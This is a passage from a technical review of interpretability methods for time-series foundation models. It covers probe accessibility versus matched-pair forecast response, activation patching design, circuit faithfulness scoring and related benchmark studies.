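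*Aionoscope* (Chemeris, Jin and Balestriero, 2026) applied one probing procedure to 37 systems, each a pretrained model together with the code that extracts its hidden states. Its generator builds each series from one, two or three of 14 components, including trends, sine waves, spikes and level changes. It also records 34 parameters, such as slopes, frequencies and event times.

At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all positions and trained two linear probes on the averages. One predicted which components were present, and they scored it by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The other predicted the parameters, and they scored it by R², the share of variance explained. R² is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and negative for one that does worse.

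Most systems did well on the components and much worse on the parameters. The average AUROC was above 0.90 for 32 of the 37 systems, but the best average R² was 0.689, from MantisV2, a small 4.2-million-parameter model. Chronos-2 had an AUROC of 0.963 and an R² of 0.365. When Chemeris and colleagues gave the same probe the true parameters as input, it reached an R² of 0.999, so the probe could output them accurately.

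Simple statistics of the raw series predicted these parameters with an R² between 0.27 and 0.53, depending on the length of the series. The R² values for Chronos-2 and TimesFM (0.381) are within that range. The comparison is rough because each model received series of a length suited to it, but it provides little evidence that pretraining made the parameters easier to read.

Results also differed widely between parameters, which the average does not show. On mixtures of three components, the median R² across systems was 0.91 for the frequency of a sine wave, 0.63 for the slope of a linear trend, 0.58 for the size of a level change, 0.30 for the time of that change and 0.02 for the phase of a sine wave. Averaging over positions may explain some of the failures on timing and phase, because it discards information about where in the series something happened. Chemeris and colleagues therefore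 treat a success as stronger evidence than a failure.

In 88 of 111 runs, the best layer for reading parameters was not the last one, so a benchmark that probed only each model's final layer would understate what these models represent.

Frequency is one of the easiest properties to read in *Aionoscope* but one of the hardest in the study by Pandey and colleagues. The range of frequencies tested may explain much of the difference. In the main experiment of Yang and colleagues, a history could contain between a sixteenth of a cycle and 102 cycles, and accessibility ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 across models. When they used a single wave with two to eight cycles and less noise, accessibility was at least 0.98 for every model. Any claim that a model represents frequency should therefore come with the range of frequencies and the noise level.

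### The matched-pair test

To test whether the forecast depends on a property, Yang and colleagues generate matched pairs, two series with the same random noise that differ in one chosen parameter. For a trend, the test works like this:

1. Generate a history and its future with one slope.
2. Generate both again with a different slope, keeping the noise and everything else the same.
3. Give each history to the frozen model separately, and subtract the first forecast from the second. This is the forecast change.
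4. Subtract the first true future from the second. This is the reference change.
5. Compare the two changes.

The noise is the same in both futures, so it cancels out of the reference change. If random shocks keep affecting the process, as in an autoregression, no model can predict them, so Yang and colleagues set the future shocks to zero. Because both histories are ordinary examples of the process, the tester doesn't have to invent replacement values, as they would in a deletion test.

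The comparison uses the response coefficient, the slope of the forecast change on the reference change:

u = Σ q(h) r(h) / Σ r(h)²

q(h) is the forecast change at step h minus its average over the forecast, and r(h) is the reference change centred in the same way. A coefficient of 1 means the forecast changed by the expected amount, 0 means no matching change, and a negative value means a change in the opposite direction.

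For example, suppose electricity demand in one series has been rising by 1 megawatt an hour and has reached 400 megawatts. Over the next four hours it will be 401, 402, 403 and 404. In a second series, demand has been rising by 2 megawatts an hour to the same level, and will be 402, 404, 406 and 408. The reference change is the difference between the two, which is 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model forecasts the first series perfectly but gives 401.5, 403, 404.5 and 406 for the second, so its forecast changes by only 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.

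Subtracting the averages gives −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the reference and −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 for the forecast. The products of the paired values add up to 2.5 and the squares of the reference values add up to 5, so the coefficient is 2.5/5 = 0.5. A probe on the same model might recover both slopes exactly.

Other forecast changes show what the coefficient leaves out:

| Forecast change over four hours | Response coefficient |
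|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (correct) | 1 |
| 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 (half the size) | 0.5 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 (right on average, but flat) | 0 |
| −1, −2, −3, −4 (reversed) | −1 |
| 3, 0, 1, 6 (uneven) | 1 |

The uneven change gets a perfect coefficient although it is wrong at every hour. A benchmark should therefore also report the size of the remaining error.

Subtracting the average also makes the coefficient undefined for level shifts. If we change the size of the factory in the original demand series, the reference change is the same at every future hour, so subtracting its average leaves zero everywhere. Level shifts therefore need a score that keeps the average.

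Even the best forecaster responds less than fully to a change in a parameter, because noise makes it hard to tell whether the parameter has changed. Yang and colleagues estimate the coefficient of a forecaster that is given the type of process and details such as the noise level. This coefficient averages 0.995 for trends and 0.76 for autoregressive dependence. They divide the model's coefficient by the forecaster's, so a raw coefficient of 0.38 for autoregressive dependence becomes a normalised response of 0.5. A model scores above 1 if it responds more strongly than the forecaster.

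### Nine models and thirteen laws

Yang and colleagues applied both tests to Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, TimesFM 3, Toto, Moirai, Sundial, Time-MoE, TTM-R2 and Timer-XL. They used thirteen types of process, which they call laws, and usually gave the models 256 past values and asked for 16 future ones. Both scores are available for seven of the ten laws that have a single parameter, which gives 63 cells, one for each pair of law and model. The seven laws are linear trend, oscillation, autoregression, saturating growth, damped oscillation, seasonal autoregression and a short pulse.

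Accessibility was above 0.95 in 42 of the 63 cells, but the median normalised response was only 0.46. The response was within 20% of the expected size in 15 cells. It was below 0.5 in 20 of the 42 cells with high accessibility, and negative in five of those 20.

The results for linear trends show how little a probe score can reveal about the forecast:

| Model | Accessibility of trend slope | Normalised response |
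|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Toto | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Sundial | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| TTM-R2 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 |

Eight models have almost the same accessibility, but their responses range from nearly perfect to strongly reversed. In a separate check without matched pairs, the three models with negative responses produced forecasts that sloped in the opposite direction to the history.

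TimesFM 3 is the reverse case, because its forecasts follow the slope almost perfectly but a linear probe can barely recover the slope from its hidden states. A small nonlinear probe did no better (0.36). Yang and colleagues point to the model's separate detrending pathway, which can carry the trend to the forecast without passing through the hidden states they probed. On an earlier dataset with a much narrower range of slopes, accessibility for the same model was 0.997. A low probe score may therefore mean only that the researcher probed the wrong part of the model or used an unusual range of values.

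Probe scores are still informative where they differ between models. For oscillation and seasonal autoregression, models with higher accessibility also tended to respond more, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.82. But the best responses for these two laws were only 0.64 and 0.71.

Two parameters of the same process can also show opposite patterns. One law describes how a periodic heat source causes a delayed, weaker signal deeper in a material. The source's frequency had an accessibility of at least 0.98 in every model, but no model's response to it exceeded 0.56. The time that heat takes to spread was less accessible, at 0.62 to 0.89, yet six models had responses of 0.76 to 0.96.

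These tests usually changed a parameter by 2% or 5% of its range, so the scores measure sensitivity to small changes. The size of the change made little difference, except for oscillation.

The response coefficient also flatters the models somewhat. Only 8% of matched pairs passed a stricter test that required the right size, a similar shape and a limited total error. The models were better at moving the overall level of the forecast: without subtracting the averages, the median score rises from 0.42 to 0.84. (The 0.42 differs from the 0.46 above because it gives more weight to pairs with large reference changes.)

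Yang and colleagues also added trends and sine waves to real series. On a dataset of electricity transformer measurements, the response to an added trend was negative at every strength, from −1.40 for the weakest to −0.62 for the strongest. The response to the strongest trend was positive on two other datasets, at 0.89 for electricity use and 0.71 for weather. Testing on only one real background could therefore give the wrong direction for the response. These scores are also harder to interpret than those for synthetic series, because nobody knows how the best forecaster would respond on a real background.

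### Can the hidden states produce the right forecast?

When a parameter is accessible but the forecast barely responds, the later layers may be unable to produce the right response, or they may be able to but changing the input doesn't move the hidden states in a way that produces it. To distinguish these explanations, Yang and colleagues edited the hidden states directly. They computed how each forecast value reacts to a small change in each hidden value, solved for a small edit that should produce the reference change, and ran the rest of the network with that edit.

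It worked in all 63 cells. The median response was 1.00, with a relative error of 0.06, so the later layers can produce the right forecast change.

However, the forecast has only 16 values, while the edited hidden states have between 1,536 and 196,608. With far more values to adjust than to match, we expect a suitable edit to exist for almost any change in the forecast, so finding one does not show that the model normally uses it.

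The median cosine between the edits and the hidden-state changes caused by changing the input was 0.028, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In the median cell, 99.6% of the input-induced change (by squared length) was in directions that have almost no immediate effect on the forecast.

The low cosine alone does not explain the weak responses. Suppose a hidden state has two values and the forecast equals the first. The smallest edit that raises the forecast by 1 is (1, 0). If the change in the input moves the state by (1, 10), the forecast still rises by 1, but the cosine between the edit and the state's movement is only 0.10. With 99.6% of the change in directions that don't affect the forecast, even a perfect response would have a cosine of only about 0.06. The same linear approximation predicts that the input-induced change will move the forecast by only 0.28 of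 the reference change, which is more informative than the cosine.

Yang and colleagues also found that the edits for different inputs were similar. In the median cell, 16 directions were enough to keep 90% of the response. This does not establish that these directions are the model's internal control for the parameter, because the results were similar when they shuffled the targets, so that each edit had to produce the reference change of a different input from the same law. The number of directions was the same in 51 of the 63 cells, and the correct targets did better on both measures of compactness in only six.

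If the directions were specific to the right response for each input, wrong targets should have needed more of them. A few directions therefore seem to be enough to change the network's forecasts, whether the target is right or wrong. This is to be expected if a layer affects the forecast in much the same way for every input, because 16 directions can then produce any change in a forecast of 16 values. The result shows that the forecasts are easy to edit, but not that the model stores or uses the parameter in those directions.

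The shuffled control is uninformative in the nine of 63 cells that use linear trends, because the same change in slope gives every pair the same reference change, so shuffling makes no difference. The correct targets did better than random targets of the same size in 40 cells, so the directions may partly reflect the typical shape of the forecast changes under each law.

Mavani and colleagues blended hidden states from series with large upcoming spikes into the hidden states of calm series. This moved a probe's prediction of future spikes in the intended direction in all five data splits. But on average, fewer than half of the forecasts became spikier than they did when the blended hidden states came from a randomly chosen series.

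### Changing the process, the input or the world

In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) also changed one parameter of a generator and kept the noise the same. They tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on six patterns, with six parameter values and 50 samples of noise for each pattern. They estimated the parameter from the forecast and compared it with the estimate from the history, rather than comparing the forecast change with a reference change.

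Jander and colleagues found that both models preserved the wavelength of a sine wave at every value tested, from 5 to 100 steps. They added very little noise and checked only the dominant wavelength, which may explain why their result differs from the weak oscillation responses that Yang and colleagues found (0.64 for Chronos-2 and 0.46 for TimesFM 2.5). For a single wave with two to eight cycles, Yang and colleagues measured response coefficients of 1.02 and 0.97.

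The models did worse on a trend that reverses at regular intervals. Chronos-2 lost the pattern when the reversals were 50 or more steps apart, and TimesFM-2.5 lost it when they were 25 or more apart. The histories had only 200 steps, so wider spacing also meant fewer reversals, and Jander and colleagues acknowledge that the number of reversals may matter more than the distance between them.

They also conclude that both models overestimate persistence, because the forecasts of autoregressive series were smoother than the histories. However, the best forecast of such a series is also smoother than its history, because it leaves out the noise. If φ is 0.6 and the last value is 2, the best forecast is 1.2, 0.72, 0.43 and so on. If φ is 0, the best forecast is a flat line, and φ cannot be estimated from it. Small ripples in a nearly flat forecast could therefore produce a high estimate of φ even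 if the model had inferred φ correctly from the history. Comparing the forecast with the best possible one avoids this problem.

Both studies change the process that generates the whole history, but users often want to change only one input. Many recent models accept covariates, which are additional series such as prices or temperatures whose future values the user can supply. A user can raise the planned price, run the model again and treat the difference between the forecasts as the effect of the price.

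That difference describes how the model behaves, which may not match how the world behaves. Suppose hot weather raises both the price of electricity and the demand for it, while price has no effect on demand. If price and demand each equal temperature plus independent noise, and temperature and both noise terms have a variance of 1, regressing demand on price gives a slope of 1/2. A model that has learned this association will raise its demand forecast by 0.5 for every unit added to the price. An attribution that reports this dependence describes the model correctly, but a planner who concludes from it that raising the price would increase demand will be wrong.

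Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, measured this error in Chronos-2, TiRex-2, TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5 with an added regression for covariates. Bai generated histories in which a third series influenced both the control and the outcome, and others in which the control varied independently, as in an experiment. For both kinds of history, Bai measured how much the forecast changed when the control was higher. If a model had identified the real effect, the change would be the same for both. Bai calls the difference between the two changes the confounding gap, and set the criteria for judging it before testing any foundation model.

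None of the four models passed. When the true effect was zero, their estimated effects were between 0.44 and 0.72 from the confounded histories and 0.00 from the experimental ones. A regression that left out the third series gave 0.42. Across the other settings, three models had gaps about 1.3 to 1.8 times as large as those of a regression on the same history. These gaps exceeded the range Bai had specified in advance, so the models are formally "unclassified".

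No method could have separated the effect from the association while the third series was hidden. Bai therefore also built pairs of processes whose control and outcome series look the same but whose true effects differ, and gave the models the third series, including its future. Regression then recovered the whole difference between the effects, while Chronos-2 recovered 75% and TiRex-2 34%.

Probing made the same two models look better. Linear probes on the hidden states distinguished confounded histories from experimental ones with an accuracy of 96% for Chronos-2 and 94% for TiRex-2, and recovered the true effect with an R² between 0.71 and 0.90. Regression statistics from the raw history did even better, with an accuracy of 99.8% and an R² of 0.997. The networks had therefore preserved information that was already in the raw history, but their forecasts made little use of it.

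On real equipment, a wind tunnel with fans that the experimenters controlled, the error went in the other direction, and the models' responses were only 0.2 to 0.5 times the real effect. The content of the history also seems to matter. *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control* (2026) found that foundation models recovered a simulated heat pump's response to a control only when the history included deliberate variation in that control.

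An interpretability benchmark should score explanations against the model's response to an edited input, even when that response is wrong. Checking whether the response matches a real effect tests the model rather than the explanation, and requires a reference answer from an experiment or a simulator.

### Two scores for each property

A suite should report accessibility and forecast response separately, because their average can be similar for opposite failures. For TimesFM 3, a trend scores 0.37 on accessibility and 1.01 on forecast response, while the width of a pulse scores 0.99 and 0.33. The averages are 0.69 and 0.66, although the model follows the trend almost perfectly and responds only weakly to the pulse's width.

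Each score also needs its own reference. For accessibility, the suite should report the result alongside those of the four controls, and state the range of parameter values and how positions were combined. For forecast response, it should report the coefficient, the remaining error and the change in level, each measured on several backgrounds.

The suite can also use matched pairs to rank explanation methods, if submitters have to predict the response coefficient for each model and law before the suite measures it. For example, one method might predict a coefficient of 1, meaning that the forecast responds fully, for any parameter with an accessibility above 0.95. In the data of Yang and colleagues, that prediction would cover 42 cells and be wrong by more than 0.5 in 23 of them.

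## How should an intervention inside the model be designed and scored?

Yang and colleagues could edit a forecaster's hidden states to produce almost any change in its forecast, so a successful edit alone is weak evidence of how the model normally works. An experimenter testing a claim about mechanism has to choose what to replace, what to replace it with and how to measure the result, and each choice can change the conclusion.

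### One patching test, step by step

Suppose a researcher claims that one attention head in the electricity demand forecaster detects the opening of the factory. Activation patching can test this as follows:

1. Choose a base series. Here it is the 14 days of demand with the factory, for which the model forecasts an average of 460 megawatts.
2. Choose a counterfactual series. Here it has the same noise and daily cycle but no factory, and the forecast averages 400.
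3. Choose a component and its positions, such as the head's output at every patch that includes hours after the opening.
4. Run the model on the counterfactual series and save the head's output. Run it again on the base series, put the saved output in place of the head's own, and let all later layers recompute.
5. Measure the output. Suppose the average forecast falls to 418.
6. Divide the change by the largest change the swap could be expected to cause: (460 − 418) / (460 − 400) = 0.70.

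Patching unrelated heads in the same way shows whether 0.70 is unusual. Patching from a donor series that also has the factory but has different noise shows how far the forecast moves when nothing relevant has changed.

The test can also run in reverse, by copying the head's output from the factory run into the run without it. The two directions can disagree when several heads are involved. Suppose two heads both detect the factory:

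| How later layers combine the heads | Remove the factory signal from one head | Insert the factory signal into one head |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Forecast stays at 460 | Forecast rises to 460 |
| Both heads are needed | Forecast falls to 400 | Forecast stays at 400 |

A suite should run both tests, because either one alone would miss the head in one of the two cases. In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) patch in both directions between series with and without an event. They also use donors with a distractor, a similar pattern that should not affect the forecast.

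Components that come later in a layer have an advantage in patching tests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, tested PatchTST, in which each layer applies attention and then a feed-forward network. They shuffled the input in chunks of 16 steps, restored one component's original output in the first layer, and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned. Restoring the feed-forward network helped more than restoring attention on seven of eight datasets. But the feed-forward network's original output was computed from attention's original output, so restoring it restored the contributions of both. Kim and Kim therefore draw conclusions only from the attention result. Patching single connections instead of whole outputs would separate the two contributions.

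### Zero, mean or resampled replacement

Suppose a head in a model that works on raw megawatts passes the recent level of demand to later layers, and the data come from towns using about 100 megawatts and cities using about 400. Replacing the head's output with zero gives later layers a demand level of zero. Replacing it with the dataset average gives them a level of 250, which no town or city has. A value resampled from another series is a real level, but it might combine a town's level with a city's daily swing of 100 megawatts. Only the value from the matched counterfactual changes the factory and nothing else.

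In the language-model benchmark *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use counterfactual inputs throughout so that a component only takes values it could actually produce. They also warn that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. If the donor series differs only in having no factory, the test concerns the factory, but if it is a random series, the test concerns everything that differs between the two series.

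Setting a component to zero can overstate its importance. When Kim and Kim set attention to zero in trained PatchTST models, the average squared error rose by 14.4%, but models they trained without attention were only 2.0% worse than the originals. Part of the damage may therefore come from giving later layers inputs they had never received in training, although the feed-forward network may also have learned to compensate for the missing attention during retraining. Zeroing shows that a frozen network relies on a component, but not that the task requires it.

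### Scoring a whole circuit

The usual score for a circuit, with everything outside it replaced, is

faithfulness = (circuit score − empty score) / (full score − empty score)

The full score is the intact model's score, and the empty score is the model's score with every component replaced. If the circuit scores 8, the empty circuit 2 and the full model 10, faithfulness is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. Without subtracting the empty score, the circuit would get 8 / 10 = 0.80, and the empty circuit would get 2 / 10 = 0.20 instead of 0.

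Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components reduce the effect being measured. Suppose one component raises the demand forecast from 400 to 480 megawatts after the factory opens, and another lowers it to 460, towards the long-run average. A circuit without the second component forecasts 480, so its faithfulness is (480 − 400) / (460 − 400) = 1.33. Whether a score above 1 is good depends on what the circuit is meant to explain.

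Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores. Both measure faithfulness, f, over circuits of many sizes, where k is the share of the model's connections that the circuit keeps:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards methods that find components with a positive effect on performance, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards methods that find every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones, and zero is best. Both metrics cover many circuit sizes, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single choice of cut-off.

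In practice, they estimate the integrals from ten sizes. With only three sizes and the trapezoid rule, which averages the values at neighbouring sizes, two imaginary methods might compare like this:

| Method | f, empty circuit | f, half the connections | f, full model | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.55 |

Method B scores better on CPR because its half-size circuit leaves out components that suppress the output, while Method A scores better on CMD because its circuit behaves like the model. CMD is the better default for a time series suite because an explanation of a forecaster usually has to cover the forecaster's mistakes too.

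### What MIB found in language models

Mueller and colleagues compared circuit methods on four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

A version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average. On IOI in GPT-2, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Methods that select whole components did much worse than methods that select connections, probably because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing connections. Circuits found with counterfactual replacements scored better than those found with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the evaluation also uses counterfactual replacements.

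Mueller and colleagues trained a known IOI circuit into one further network, as in InterpBench, so they could check the connections directly using AUROC. Another integrated gradients variant scored 0.81 and random circuits scored 0.44. Patching every connection exactly, the slow procedure that the gradient methods approximate, scored only 0.28, although it had the best CMD of any method on GPT-2 for the same task (0.02). They suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effects of single connections do not predict the effect of removing many at once. This is only one network, but it shows why a suite needs known mechanisms as well as faithfulness scores.

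MIB's other track tests claims that part of a hidden state holds a particular variable. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by computing a carry of 1. If researchers replace the carry with its value from 30 + 47, which is 0, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

Distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the hidden state from examples of the variable, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than raw neurons, the individual values of the hidden state. For the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question in Gemma-2, accuracy averaged over layers was 77% for distributed alignment search, 63% for selected neurons and 51% for selected autoencoder features. The lead of distributed alignment search is unsurprising, because it is the only one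 of these methods that learns its features from the variable. The result also concerns variables that researchers had specified in advance, so it does not show whether sparse autoencoders can help to discover new ones.

A low score can also mean that the proposed variable does not exist. No method found the carry convincingly, and Mueller and colleagues accept that the models may not compute one. Very high scores can be just as uninformative. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 to add three numbers and tested several hypotheses about the steps it used. The hypothesis that the model holds the total was perfectly accurate at every layer, even early ones where the three numbers were still separate, because the researchers allowed swaps of 256 dimensions, enough to transfer everything that affected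 the answer. A suite should therefore report how specific a hypothesis is and how well swapping the entire hidden state would have done.

Later results improved on these baselines. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report gains in circuit finding from averaging several methods and from discarding connections whose effect changes sign between samples of the data. No method scored best on both CPR and CMD. In the variable track, nonlinear versions of distributed alignment search raised average accuracy for the variable representing a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. However, Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods are flexible enough to "find" variables that the model does not contain, as powerful probes can.

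### When the worse circuit gets the better score

A search for circuits can only succeed if its scoring method gives better circuits higher scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness does this, defining it as the similarity between the output probabilities of the circuit and the model. They took pairs of circuits of equal size and measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on unseen prompts, with resampled values outside the circuit. A pair is misranked if the circuit that matches the model's answers less often has the higher faithfulness.

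The table shows the share of misranked pairs among circuits that four automated methods found, on four tasks in pretrained language models:

| Discovery method | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| The same with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge version of subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

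Under resampling, the mistakes were usually small. The preferred circuit's rate of agreement with the model's answers was on average 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points lower, depending on the method. Some reversals of this size are expected, because a tiny shift in probability can change one answer while a larger shift may leave another unchanged.

Geng and colleagues also made circuits without a discovery method, by swapping components in and out of published ones. One task was to complete a year so that it is later than a given year. On this task, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of circuit pairs with resampled replacements and 53.4% with zeros, which is no better than chance. The mistakes were large, as the circuits wrongly ranked higher were 25.5 percentage points worse on average. For one InterpBench network, whose true circuit is known, scoring with zeros misranked 71.7% of comparisons between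 that circuit and an altered version.

Resampling had the lowest error rate in all four of these language-model tasks when Geng and colleagues compared altered circuits with each other. But they also used resampling to decide which circuit behaved better, which favours it over means and zeros.

They attribute this to context distortion, meaning that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. For example, suppose a head in the demand forecaster subtracts the long-run average of 421 megawatts from the recent level of 460 and gets a shift of 39. If the component that supplies the average lies outside the circuit and the tester sets its output to zero, the head computes a shift of 460. A circuit with the right head may then forecast worse than one that copies yesterday's demand.

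To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set that reversed the wrong preference when restored, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

This is good evidence that context affects these rankings, but the search tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair and needed only one to work. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily restoration reverses those rankings too. Restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not compute by itself, so Geng and colleagues do not offer restoration as a new score. They also judge which circuit is better by its behaviour, and two different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

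For a time series suite, it seems safest to use faithfulness to reject bad circuits but not to choose between circuits with similar scores. A circuit should keep its rank under several kinds of replacement and on inputs not used to find it.

### Does the edit change only what it should?

If editing a "trend" feature makes the forecast steeper but also doubles the daily swing, the feature controls more than the trend. Specificity is how well an edit leaves everything but its target unchanged. MIB tests it with questions about cities. Half concern the attribute that researchers edit, such as the country, and half concern another attribute, such as the language, which should stay the same. Swapping the whole hidden state does badly on this test because it changes every attribute.

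Some published edits of forecasters are about that broad. *time2time* (2025) rescales each dimension of a forecaster's hidden states so that its mean and spread over time match those from another series. Such an edit can show that these statistics affect the forecast, but it cannot isolate one property. Narrower edits are hard to make. When Kim and Kim tried to erase single properties from PatchTST's hidden states, the procedure removed 33% to 94% of the 128 dimensions. A comparison with erasing random labels was also inconclusive.

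Sparse autoencoder features should make narrower edits possible, but a feature can match the right direction and still do nothing. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a small network that represents 22 known properties in eight dimensions and trained sparse autoencoders on its hidden states. By the usual standard, an autoencoder has found a property if one of its features points in almost the same direction as that property, with a cosine of at least 0.90. Bal then checked whether the matching feature became active when the property was present, and what removing or increasing the feature did.

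In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of 22 matched features were inert, meaning that they never became active when their property was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained one. One cause is that the network can store two properties in opposite directions. The usual matching method ignores sign, so it can match a single feature to both properties. But the feature cannot take negative values, so it becomes active for one property and stays at zero for the other.

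Removing such a feature has no effect when the second property is present, because the feature is inactive then. Yet adding a negative amount of it produces that property very precisely. Ablation and steering therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the feature affects the second property. Rising and falling trends are an obvious candidate for such a pair in a forecaster, though this is an inference from a toy network. A suite should ablate a trend feature on both rising and falling series, and steer it in both directions.

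The toy results are weak evidence of how common the problem is in large models. In a published autoencoder for GPT-2, Bal found matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of those was inert.

For forecasting models, the generator can supply the list of properties that an edit should leave unchanged. After an edit to the trend, the suite can measure the change in slope and compare it with changes in the level, the size and timing of the daily cycle, and the width of the forecast distribution. The suite should divide each change by the typical range of that property, so that changes in megawatts and hours can be compared.

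### How certain is the score?

Patching scores are averages over a limited number of inputs and interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes that researchers define the average before they estimate it, by stating the distributions of inputs and interventions and a score between 0 and 1. For the factory example, the quantity might be "the average share of the forecast change that this head removes, over series with one level shift of 20 to 100 megawatts at a random time".

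If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.05, this requires 738 tests. The formula no longer holds if researchers keep checking the result and stop when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often anyone looks. A version that adapts to the variation in the data needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simple one in Asiaee's experiments.

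On IOI in GPT-2, a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the model's normal behaviour, and 102 tests were enough to establish that the true average was at least 90%. A circuit of three heads recovered 96.4% and passed the same threshold after 110 tests. The intervals are sound, but they don't establish which circuit describes the mechanism better. Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating a quantity reliably from choosing the right quantity.

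The distribution from which interventions are drawn can affect a score more than sampling error does. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped with its value from another image, the simplified network agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%.

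Three further problems arise when this approach is applied to forecasters:

- The simple version needs scores between 0 and 1, so values outside that range have to be clipped. If a patch recovers 150% of the forecast change in one series and 50% in another, the average is 100%, but clipping lowers it to 75%. If it recovers 100% in one and −100% in another, clipping raises the average from 0 to 50%. A suite should use a wider fixed range and rescale it.
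- Overlapping windows from one long series are not independent. A thousand windows from ten series may be worth little more than ten tests, so the suite should sample whole series.
- Researchers often test many heads and report the best. With 144 heads, as in GPT-2 Small, a simple correction divides δ by 144 and raises the number of tests per head from 738 to 1,732. Another solution is to choose on one set of series and confirm on another. In their patching of TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, fixed the layer, tokens and strength before an independent confirmation.

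### What changes for forecasters

The findings on misranking, autoencoder features and certification come from language models, a digit classifier and toy networks. How large these effects are in forecasters is unknown. Their causes, such as components that depend on each other, apply to any transformer, but forecasters differ from the models studied in ways that affect the design of the test.

**The output is a curve.** A language model's answer is right or wrong, while a patch may change some forecast hours and not others. Choi and colleagues measure a forecast's response to an event with projection gain, which is the response coefficient of Yang and colleagues without the averages subtracted:

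G = Σ D(h) Q(h) / Σ Q(h)²

Here D(h) is the change in the forecast at step h, and Q(h) is the true response. In a patching test, Q should instead be the difference between the model's own forecasts for the counterfactual and base series.

Suppose this difference is −60 megawatts at each of four hours. A patch that lowers all four forecasts by 30 megawatts has a gain of 0.5, and so does a patch that lowers the first two by 60 and leaves the others unchanged. The component patched in the second case may affect only the near future, which can't be seen from the gain alone, so a suite should publish the effect at every step of the horizon.

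Effects can also appear at the wrong step. In another experiment by Choi and colleagues, the target is a delayed copy of a second series, so changing one past value should change exactly one forecast step. Their error measure compares the responses at all steps with this ideal. If a model with eight forecast steps responds correctly at the right step but also responds a tenth as strongly at each of the other seven, the error is √(7 × 0.01) = 0.26. The same measure would work well as a specificity score for patches.

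**There may be no behaviour to explain.** If the two forecasts barely differ, dividing an intervention's effect by their difference gives a huge, meaningless score. Choi and colleagues found only small average responses to events in TiRex-2 and two other models, even without a delay. MIB includes only models that answer at least 75% of a task's questions correctly. A forecasting suite needs a similar rule, but based on how far the forecast changes rather than how accurate it is, because a large but wrong response also has a mechanism.

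**The output is often a distribution.** An error measure such as CRPS, which *Dissecting Chronos* uses to score ablations, depends on what happened later, so it can improve when a patch makes the forecast less like the model's own. A distance between two forecast distributions F and G avoids this:

d(F, G) = ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz

For single-number forecasts, d is the absolute difference. One way to define a circuit's faithfulness is then 1 − d(circuit, full) / d(empty, full). If the full model forecasts 460, the empty circuit 400 and the circuit 445, the score is 1 − 15/60 = 0.75. A circuit that overshoots to 475 also scores 0.75, so this definition penalises overshooting, as CMD does.

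**Normalisation lets information bypass the network.** Many forecasters subtract the input's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and reverse both steps at the end. The factory raises the mean of the demand series from 400 to about 421 megawatts.

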